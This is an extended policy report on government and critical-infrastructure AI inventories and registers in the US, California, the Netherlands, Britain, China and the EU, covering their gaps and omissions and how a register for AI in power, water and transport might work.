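GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of the 20 agencies with inventories in 2022 had given complete information on every use. The other 15 had missing or wrong entries. Agencies had not stated whether 346 of the 1,241 uses were planned or already running. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

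Nine agencies wrongly included research in their AI inventories. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the guidance, according to FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports*. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote their own descriptions of each project's stage because none of the options on the form fitted and there was no "other". The Department of Energy said it produced a larger and more accurate inventory in its second year, after receiving clearer guidance.

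The Department of Homeland Security reviewed entries before adding them to its AI inventory but did not check whether they were AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses it listed turned out not to be AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Agencies must also decide which uses are "high-impact" and, for those, report on testing before deployment, likely effects, monitoring, appeals and any waivers they have granted. Under the Biden administration, similar duties applied when AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to uses in which AI is "the principal basis" for the outcome.

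Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025 (12.3 percent of the total), compared with 351 (16.5 percent) under the earlier test. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept such a label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

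An outsider can hardly check such a reason, because it depends on how much weight officials give to a program's output. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that its uses were not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection applied the high-impact label to uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices also gave different ratings to what seems to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Supervisors would face the same difficulty with a control room whose staff almost always follow a program's advice.

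### How California reported none

In 2023 California's legislature ordered an inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". The law, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose to use. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", such as decisions about access to housing, education, work, credit or health care, or decisions in criminal justice.

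The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025). Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters (2025) pointed to two systems that seemed to belong on the list. The prisons department used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used Thomson Reuters software to give benefit claimants fraud scores, and the department paused payments to 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays of 2020. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software.

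Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, found the result surprising because so many agencies use risk scores. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems across the state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that each agency had to interpret the law for itself. He added that even where an agency had a contract for a system, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

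The next inventory came out in June 2026, more than five months late, and listed six systems in use: COMPAS, the Thomson Reuters software, two more tools for assessing prisoners and parolees, and two that California State University uses to detect cheating. The prisons department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The legal definition had not changed between the two inventories, so unclear wording alone cannot explain why the first was empty.

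The entries themselves are fairly detailed. In shortened form, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes the fraud software like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Identifies risky claims, so that staff can ask the claimant for more information |
| People affected | Claimants for unemployment insurance |
| Alternative | Checking claims by hand |
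| Accuracy | The department tracks false positives and other measures, and adjusts the models with the supplier |
| Bias | Internal reviews |
| Appeals | Staff review all output; claimants can go to a judge |
| Data | Names and addresses, criminal records, location of mobile devices |

The entry gives the software's purpose and supplier but no error rate, and it does not mention the payments that the department stopped in 2020. It shows that the department measures the system's condition but does not include the measurements.

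The technology department attributed the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings where it asked agencies, for example, whether the automated features were switched on and whether anyone was materially affected. But by its own account, it interviewed only agencies that had already reported a system. This helps remove wrong entries, and six agencies withdrew seven systems, but it is a poor way to find missing ones. Press coverage of the empty list and a second chance to report after the deadline may have done more to bring in the new entries.

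Two of the withdrawn systems belonged to Caltrans, the state's transport department, which used them to study traffic and the safety of vulnerable road users. Caltrans concluded that neither materially affected any "natural person", because they informed research rather than decisions about individuals. This was a reasonable reading of the law, but a program that controls a city's water pumps also makes no decisions about individuals, and an error in it could affect everyone in the city. California's Department of Water Resources had to answer the same survey and does not appear in the inventory, yet it could be using a great deal of AI to move water without having broken the rule.

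### Omissions without consequences

The US Small Business Administration began using machine learning in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but it left AI off its inventory for years. It told GAO's auditors for their 2023 report that it had no uses of AI. Officials later explained that they had not looked outside the office of the chief information officer.

In 2024 the SBA introduced an agency-wide form and compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses at various stages, which was a large improvement. The agency never published the list, although it had promised on its website to release an inventory by December 2024. When GAO asked why, officials could not explain, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

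The SBA did not publish an inventory while it was relying on AI. It published one in March 2026, by which time it had paused its use of AI for a year. The inventory listed seven uses, all in early development and without any end users.

In response, GAO recommended that the SBA write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory. A House committee went a little further and unanimously approved a bill that would require the SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year, according to FedScoop. California's technology department took a milder approach to the six agencies that had not answered its first survey, and planned only to contact their executives.

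Agencies that list a system can also leave out the most important details with little consequence. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses that American agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required risk-management information. OMB could detect these omissions by looking for empty cells or the words "in progress".

### Counting what is missing in the Netherlands and Britain

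The Dutch government introduced a public register of algorithms after a scandal in which the authorities used an algorithm to help identify suspected childcare benefit fraudsters. Officials wrongly accused thousands of people, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. All 70 replied, and they named 433 systems (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, full Dutch text). Only 5 percent of these, about 22, were in the public register (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Focus on AI in central government*, 2024, in English).

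The comparison makes the register look a little less complete than it is. Not every AI system has to be in it, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), and 167 of the 433 were experiments. But even if all 22 entries were among the 120 systems in regular use, the register would have covered only about 18 percent of those.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. For more than half of the systems, they had not weighed the risks against the benefits. An organisation that has never assessed a system cannot reliably tell whether it is risky enough to need registering, so a register limited to high-risk systems will tend to miss unassessed ones. The auditors' figures were also self-reported, but when auditors asked directly, organisations reported about twenty times as many systems as the register held.

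Britain's government has a similar list, based on policy rather than statute. In February 2024 it announced that all central departments would have to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Other public bodies are only encouraged to do so, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, and any organisation may withhold information that could, for example, harm law enforcement or help people cheat the system. Each record has a plain summary for the public and a more technical part for experts, as Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains.

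In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The government then committed to publishing, by the end of the year, a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified as of March 2025. It met the target, and the total has reached 125, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account published by the OECD's AI observatory.

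The British target worked better than a general duty to report because it combined a deadline with a known number of tools, so officials could see which records were still missing. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. Departments had also drawn up the list themselves, so a tool they overlooked in March 2025 would not have counted as missing in December.

### Lists that nobody relies on

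People who need a list for their work notice its mistakes. A fire inspector with a wrong address finds out on arrival, but a wrong entry in an AI inventory may never inconvenience anyone. The American inventories contain signs that a lack of users harms them, though this evidence is more indirect than the evidence that unclear definitions or missing checks do.

The most telling gap in the US inventories is the lack of stable reference numbers. Some agencies give their AI uses no identifier, and OMB left identifiers out of the combined lists it released for 2023 and 2024. Brookings therefore had to match uses between years by agency and name, and would have missed any use an agency had renamed. Anyone at OMB tracking particular systems from year to year would have needed identifiers too. Contracts in the EU's supplier registers, by contrast, have codes that make them traceable.

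Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could find errors. The Internal Revenue Service's inventory had 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public could have seen at most 61. California's governor ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in 2023, and the state's technology department refused to give it to CalMatters on security grounds. Both decisions may have been justified, and an inventory of AI in power grids would need even more secrecy. But when fewer outsiders can read an inventory, its accuracy depends more on officials who have a reason to check it.

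GAO and some journalists regularly read the inventories. GAO has used them to find agencies that broke the rules, and journalists have used California's to pressure the state into giving a better answer. Both were mostly checking the inventories rather than using them to supervise the systems.

### What companies file in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has more power over omissions because companies must file before they launch a service. India's exchanges similarly must approve many trading algorithms before they are used. China's filing requirement comes from a regulation on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what users see. It covers services with "public opinion characteristics" and "social mobilization capabilities", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). These are services that could influence what many people think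 or do.

The CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The public part was usually a single page, but the regulator asks for much more. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a developer has to show how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, from age discrimination and psychological harm to breaches of "core socialist values". The CAC's local office receives the application and forwards it to the central office for the final decision.

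Companies that offer generative AI must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the provincial one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company whose product only calls a model already on file registers the product with a local regulator instead. If those registrations name the model, officials can look up which products depend on it. Most of the Western inventories would not let them do this.

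By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies filed more than half of the services that year. The CAC announced another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more services and 49 more applications for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530. A reliable count of the older algorithm filings is hard to find.

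Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2023 that the registry gives officials practical knowledge of algorithms and can be reused as a basis for later rules. The CAC's approach to generative AI supports his argument, since the agency kept the existing algorithm filing and added a second one.

It is less clear whether the filings help officials supervise a service after its launch. In May 2026 the CAC reported the first results of a "negative list" for the algorithms of food delivery and similar platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026). The original regulation was partly a response to dangerous working conditions for delivery drivers. The announcement does not show whether officials used the filings to decide which platforms to examine.

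Companies have a strong reason to file, because the Cyberspace Administration of China can keep an unfiled service off the market. This gives the Chinese registry an advantage over inventories that agencies can ignore, although there seems to be no independent audit of how many services launched without filing. The registry mainly lists services that companies offer to the public. If a hundred hospitals use the same filed chatbot, it may appear as a single entry. A program that balances the load on a power grid cannot sway public opinion, so its operator would have no reason to file it.

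## What supervisors of power, water and transport can see

Supervisors could learn little about power grids from China's registry, but those in the United States and Europe have somewhat better sources. US electricity companies must list the computers that could disturb the grid, and from December 2027 EU countries are due to register some of the AI that protects infrastructure. Neither list is designed to show which companies use AI or what they use it for.

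### Advice, automatic control and purchased products

Much of the AI that grid operators describe in public gives advice to people. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, describes how machine learning can make forecasts more accurate and give control-room staff real-time recommendations so they respond faster when demand or generation changes.

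Control room staff have good reasons to want help from AI. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 slide deck by Kroposki (2025), who works at a US national laboratory, shows that even ordinary weather can set off a large number of alarms in a control room. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter. Kroposki notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. Generative AI is the newest addition, and his slides place it at the future end of a timeline that begins with the slide rule.

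Automatic control of equipment is much older than machine learning. Relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and waterworks have long used programmed controllers to start and stop pumps. These devices follow fixed rules, but AI can do similar work. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples for the EU's AI Act, includes systems that monitor traffic and adjust the lights, or that manage locks based on water levels. The Commission wrote these examples to explain a law, and they don't show that any particular city uses such a system.

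Operators seem to have published far fewer dated accounts of AI moving valves or switches by itself than of AI forecasting. They may not be letting AI control their equipment, or they may be doing so without publicising it. Outsiders can't tell which, and supervisors often can't either.

Companies also acquire AI inside products they buy for other reasons. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* promotes machine learning for the software that utilities use to run their grids. This is marketing, so it is weak evidence of how many utilities have switched such features on, but it shows how a utility could acquire AI through an ordinary software upgrade, without starting an AI project. ESMA gave trading firms a similar warning about algorithms in software from outside suppliers.

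### The lists that American electricity companies keep

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, uses delegated powers to write and enforce mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its cybersecurity standards require companies to keep some of the most detailed equipment lists in any infrastructure sector.

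Under the CIP-002 standard, a company must identify the computer systems at its control centres, power plants and substations whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. It then grades each system as high, medium or low impact, depending mostly on what the system controls. For example, systems at the largest control centres are high impact, while those that could disable 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant are medium. The company must review the list at least every 15 months, and a senior manager must approve it.

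For low-impact systems, the company only has to list the sites that contain them, so a small power plant can appear as a single line, however many programs run there.

A companion standard, CIP-010, has long required more detail about the high- and medium-impact systems. The company must record the operating system, installed software, open network connections and security patches, and update the record within 30 days of a change. Neither standard requires the company to report whether a system uses AI.

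Suppose version 8.2 of a supplier's control-room software adds a model that recommends switching decisions. A company using the software would record a change from 8.1 to 8.2, as it would for a new screen layout. If the supplier later retrains the model without changing the version number, the record may not change. An auditor could tell from the software's name that it contains AI only if they already knew the product.

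The 15-minute test leaves out a lot of AI. If a program underestimates the next day's demand, the company may schedule too little generation and run short of power that afternoon. The program would probably not be on the list, because its error causes no harm within 15 minutes. The test was meant to find the computers a hacker could use to cause a sudden blackout, and it makes sense for that purpose. It is less suited to finding programs whose bad advice takes longer to cause harm.

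NERC's lists are probably more accurate than most government AI inventories, because auditors check companies against them and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Companies have a reason to grade their systems too low, since a lower grade means less work, but numerical thresholds such as the 1,500 megawatts leave less room for this than a test based on how much a decision depends on AI.

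But the companies keep these lists themselves, so NERC can't search them all for one supplier's product. The standards also mostly exclude the local networks that deliver power to homes, where AI may be managing batteries, solar panels and car chargers.

NERC has studied AI but has not added it to the lists. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports that NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the paper, the grid is becoming more complex, and research and new products have multiplied. The white paper is not binding, so it did not require companies to file anything.

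*AI in the Control Room*, by HSI, a company that trains control-room staff, argues that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn or update often. It suggests that utilities ask who approves a model, how they check its accuracy and how they track its updates. HSI sells training on these subjects, but it is right about the gap in the standards, because a utility could have a perfect list of its computers and still have poor answers to all three questions.

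### Thinner supervision of water, and a mixture in transport

The American water sector has no equivalent of NERC. It has roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of them in small towns. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers and automated systems. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they don't submit the assessment itself. The EPA therefore learns when a utility assessed its automated systems, but not what those systems do.

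In March 2023 the EPA tried to get more information by telling states to examine cybersecurity during their regular inspections of waterworks. Several states and two water industry associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

State regulators see the results of water-quality tests. If a program added too much chlorine, the tests might reveal it even if no one had told the regulator about the program. The Financial Markets Standards Board prefers this kind of output monitoring for trading models. But a test taken at intervals can miss a brief error, and it can't show whether a program, a pump or a person caused the problem.

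Supervision of American transport varies by type. In 2022 the Transportation Security Administration required operators of the larger pipelines and railways to identify their critical computer systems in plans submitted for its approval. The agency therefore receives information that NERC leaves with companies, although the plans are designed to keep intruders out.

In these sectors, American supervisors routinely receive reports about automation itself only for cars. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It amended the order in 2025 but kept it in force. The reports identify the vehicle and the type of system involved. The order doesn't cover AI that controls a city's traffic lights.

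The federal government's own AI inventory adds little, because it covers agencies and most utilities are private or local.

### What CISA advises operators to record

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises operators in all these sectors but supervises few of them. In August 2025 it and several partners published guidance on how to list operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends recording details such as each device's manufacturer, model, location and importance. An operator that does this can quickly check whether it owns a faulty controller. Like NERC's lists, the inventory describes devices, so it need not show which ones contain a trained model.

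Four months later, nine agencies from seven countries jointly published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA warns in particular that a model of a physical process can drift, or become less accurate as the process changes, and that AI can lead operators to bypass safety procedures. Drift is hard for a supervisor to see because the equipment keeps running. A model that learned how a pump behaved when new may give slightly worse advice every month as the pump wears out.

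According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the guidance calls for continuous testing, human oversight and plans for incidents that involve AI. It also encourages operators to ask suppliers how they use AI in their products. This is probably the most useful advice for seeing where AI is in use, since operators may have no other way to find out.

All of this is voluntary, and operators don't have to tell CISA whether they have followed any of it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among waterworks, sent them the guidance a day after its publication, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). There is no comparable channel for sending information about the waterworks' AI back to the government.

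### Incident reports that may miss AI errors

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The duty begins only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and has struggled to finish it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains that CISA had to call off public meetings planned for March and April 2026 because its parent department's funding lapsed. It held them in June and then aimed to finish the rule in September. The rule was still being developed on 4 September, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026),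 and was unfinished on 21 September, when Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) last described its progress.

Even a finished rule would cover only some AI failures. The law defines a cyber incident as something that endangers a computer system or its information "without lawful authority". A waterworks may therefore have to report a hacker who alters the data its AI relies on. It probably wouldn't have to report the AI misreading correct data and emptying a reservoir, because the waterworks authorized the AI to run the system.

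Electricity companies do report physical failures, whatever the cause. They must tell the Department of Energy when, for example, more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more. A supervisor would hear about a large blackout that began with a bad AI forecast, but might not learn of the forecast's role. The company might honestly describe the event as a shortage of generation, especially if nobody had yet checked the forecasting program.

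An executive order of October 2023 required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI in that sector. GAO reviewed the first assessments in December 2024. None had fully measured risk, because none combined the amount of harm AI could do with the likelihood of that harm. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve the template it had given the agencies, and the department agreed.

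A better template would have helped, but the agencies also lacked the facts to fill it in. An agency can imagine how AI might damage a water system without knowing whether any waterworks uses it that way, but it needs at least a rough count of deployments to estimate how likely the damage is. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the requirement to repeat the assessments every year.

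### Which infrastructure AI counts in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a register of AI in infrastructure. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the second item covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, safety components are systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. The Act's registration rules apply only to AI that meets this definition.

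The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, try to show where the boundary lies. The Commission's examples include these:

| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | Not high-risk |
| Works as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk |
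| Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance | Not high-risk |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for instance every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |

The fifth and sixth examples are hard to tell apart because both systems analyze the grid and leave the decision to a person. The European Commission reasons that the outage warning is only one of several precautions and that a false alarm would not cause an outage. But a missed outage could be serious if staff had come to rely on the warnings. The Commission accepts that an error in the forecast could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but it sees no direct link between the forecasting system and that harm.

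ERCOT describes using AI for forecasts and advice in its control room. If European operators use AI in a similar way, the register will leave out much of that use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act seven weeks after the draft guidelines appeared, may have changed again what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or improved performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A long blackout endangers people who depend on medical equipment at home, so a supervisor could argue that the grid forecast is now a safety component. A supplier could answer that the amendment was meant to narrow the definition. Both arguments are reasonable, and the final guidelines will need to settle the question.

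McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, notes that for a system to be high-risk, the draft also requires its user to be a "critical entity", an organisation that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. A pressure monitor would be high-risk at a designated waterworks but not at an undesignated one. RTR, the Austrian regulator, draws the directive and the AI Act as two circles that only partly overlap.

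A waterworks also doesn't have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated a critical entity, so a supplier may not know that it is selling a high-risk system. The draft's solution is to let the waterworks demand compliance in its purchasing documents without giving the reason. This keeps the list of critical entities from potential attackers, but it depends on every purchasing department remembering to ask.

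### Who must file, and what

Most providers of high-risk AI under Annex III will have to register their systems in an EU database before selling them. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for the database, most of which will be public. Infrastructure is an exception: paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 49*, the amended text of the registration rules, requires infrastructure systems to be "registered at national level", presumably because a public list of infrastructure's safety systems would help attackers.

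The paragraph doesn't specify who has to register infrastructure systems. Other paragraphs of Article 49 give the duty to providers and to public authorities that use the systems, but those paragraphs exclude infrastructure. The Act's general list of providers' duties doesn't settle the question, because it refers to the paragraph that excludes infrastructure for providers. The provider is the most natural candidate, since it registers the system in most other cases. But until a country settles this in its own rules, a provider and a power company could each reasonably believe the other was responsible.

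The contents of the entry are just as uncertain. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out separate lists of information for providers and public authorities that file in the EU database, and has none for national registration. A country could copy the providers' list, which in shortened form looks like this:

- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's trade name, purpose and status
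- a short description of its data and how it works
- any certificate, the declaration that it complies with the Act, and the instructions for use
- the EU countries where it is available.

Such an entry describes a product. It gives only general information about use, because it lists countries but not the companies or sites that use the system.

If a supplier sold its pressure monitor to 40 designated waterworks in one country, the national list would contain one entry for the monitor and none of the 40 names. If another waterworks built its own monitor, the list would name it because it would be the provider. A supervisor reading the list might conclude that only one waterworks used AI to monitor pressure, when 41 did. To find the other 40, the supervisor would have to ask the supplier for its customers. Financial supervisors in the EU can already link suppliers to customers for technology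 contracts, because the firms that use the services file the register of contracts.

A country could avoid the problem by making users file as well. The Act's form for public authorities would be a reasonable model, because it records the user's name and links to the product's entry. But it has no field for the site where the system is used, and a large water company may have hundreds of sites.

If an AI system falls within Annex III but its task is minor enough, its provider may declare it not high-risk. The provider must still register it in the EU database, and the paragraph of Article 49 that requires this has no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the rules would put a minor safety component in a mostly public EU database and an important one in a national list. There may be few such minor components in practice, since McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption from high-risk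 status to be of little use for systems that directly protect infrastructure. The 2026 amendments also shortened the entries, which no longer have to explain the provider's reasoning or name the countries where the system is available.

AI that never counted as a safety component doesn't appear on any list. Neither does most AI built into trains and aircraft, which the Act handles through the rules for those products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that such AI can also be high-risk, but Article 49 requires registration only for the uses in Annex III. The transport entries on the national lists will therefore mostly cover roads.

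### Later dates and older systems

The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 49, which contains the duty to register, is in the fifth section. That duty therefore formally began in August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The mismatch looks like an oversight, and the sensible reading is that nobody has to register infrastructure AI before December 2027, because until then no system is legally high-risk under Annex III.

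Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of product, including units sold later. If a supplier sells its first pressure monitor in November 2027, it can install identical ones in 2030 without registering them. It is unclear whether retraining the model inside the monitor would count as a design change.

Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch products before the deadline, and the first national lists may be nearly empty for years. The problem is worse in infrastructure because utilities keep control equipment for decades. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they launched before the deadline. That could cover systems at many town-run waterworks, if those count as public authorities.

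For AI that falls under the rules, the Act will give supervisors access to logs and incident reports as well as a list. High-risk systems must log their operation automatically, and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. After an accident, a supervisor could request them and reconstruct what the system did, as the SEC can with trading orders. Providers must also report serious incidents, including a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A day-long blackout may not be irreversible, so it might count only if it caused other serious harm.

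Energy and water companies already have to report disruptions of essential services under the directive on critical entities. Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* notes that the AI Act is designed to avoid duplicate reports. Under the Act, a company that already has an equivalent duty needs to report only violations of fundamental rights. This saves paperwork, but a company may then report a failure at a waterworks only to an authority whose form has no question about AI.

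### Montana's policy on paper

The US state of Montana has rules specifically for infrastructure that AI controls. They are in one section of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, which is mainly meant to protect people's freedom to own and use computers. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever deploys a "critical artificial intelligence system" that controls a facility in whole or in part to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard.

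The section doesn't require anyone to file the policy or even to tell the state that the AI exists. An operator doesn't have to write the policy until "after deploying the system", and the section sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. One of the standards the section names, "ISO/IEC 4200", seems to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

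An earlier, much stricter version of the bill would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Legislature also considered requiring operators to review and test their policies every year, with a plan for running the facility without AI. Legislators removed these requirements before passing the bill. The shutdown requirement would have done more for safety than a filing, since an operator can use a switch during an accident. But without a filing, the state would not have known where to check that the switch worked.

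No other American state seems to have required infrastructure operators to file a list of their AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes systems used in energy, drinking water and transport. Companies must assess whether their AI belongs in the category, manage its risks and keep records, and they may ask the science ministry to confirm their assessment. The ministry therefore hears mainly from companies that are unsure, and a company that wrongly concludes its AI is not high-impact has no reason to contact it.

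## Whether a register of AI in critical infrastructure would work

No authority seems to keep a full list of the AI systems that help run a country's electricity, water and transport. Existing regimes for trading, banking, government offices and grid equipment give some idea of what such a list could achieve. This table sets them against a supervisor's five questions:

| Regime | Use | Identity | Behaviour | Condition | Dependence |
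|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German and EU algorithm identifiers | Yes, on exchanges | Yes, but firms count differently | Yes, with order records | No | No |
| EU and British notification | Only that a firm trades by algorithm | No | Some records on request | Test details on request | No |
| India's approved algorithms | Yes, for products on sale to the public | Yes | Yes, with order records | Tests before launch | Provider and broker |
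| Consolidated Audit Trail | No | Customers, not programs | Yes | No | No |
| Regulation SCI | No | No | Only breaches of rules | Yes, once someone notices a fault | No |
| Banks' model inventories | Yes, on request | No | No | The bank's own view | Partly |
| EU register of technology suppliers | Contracts, not AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| American federal AI inventory | Yes, with gaps | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
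| China's filings | Yes, for services open to the public | No | No | Checks before launch | Sometimes |
| NERC's equipment lists | Computers, not AI | No | No | No | Software versions, on inspection |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Products, not users | No | Logs on request | Serious incidents | No |

In the better regimes, each party records a code that another party also records, so a mistake by one may show up as a mismatch. Two American brokers report the same number when an order passes between them, and EU banks enter the same code for the same cloud supplier. People also need these records for their daily work. Staff at an Indian exchange, for example, need an algorithm's identifier to switch it off. By contrast, few officials would notice a wrong entry in the federal AI inventory.

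Tracking automated systems is fairly easy in finance, because it has few exchanges, standard messages, clocks set to official time and licensed firms. In a power company, an engineer reads a forecast on a screen, and the only trace may be a decision to start a gas turbine an hour early. Firms compile the EU's register of technology suppliers from their contracts, so it doesn't depend on exchanges, messages or clocks. This makes it a better model for power and water than any regime that relies on a stream of trading orders.

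### Proposals to register AI models

The most detailed proposals for an AI register are for registers that list models, regardless of where they are used. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, to describe each model's size, training and known abilities to a secure government office. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. Developers who tried to avoid registering would draw attention to themselves. The paper presented registration as a first step towards licensing where it proved necessary, such as for models that manage the power grid.

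*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a registry. It points out that food plants, chemical makers and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already have to register, and that a government can't enforce a safety rule against a developer it doesn't know about. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of words) of data, or if it had more than 10¹² active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses when it runs). A lower threshold of 10²³ operations would apply in a few dangerous fields, such as biological weapons and nuclear technology.

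Few control-room systems would come near these thresholds. A program with ten million parameters that forecasts electricity demand is 100,000 times too small, yet a bad forecast can leave a region short of power. A model registry would also list a large model only once, whether one waterworks used it or a thousand did. McKernon and colleagues accept that the danger depends partly on where a system is used, and suggest that governments set extra requirements for AI in high-risk fields. Their registry could still support an infrastructure registry by giving each large model a standard number for operators to quote.

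Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under such laws, a water supervisor still wouldn't know which pumps depend on which developer. But supervisors could also start with companies. They already know who the large operators are, and could require them to register their AI before settling every detail of the definition.

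### What to list and when to update it

Suppose a supplier sells two versions of a fault detector, both built on the same model, to 12 grid operators that each use it at 50 substations. A register would have one entry for the detector if it listed models, two if it listed products, 12 if it listed deployments and 600 if it listed sites.

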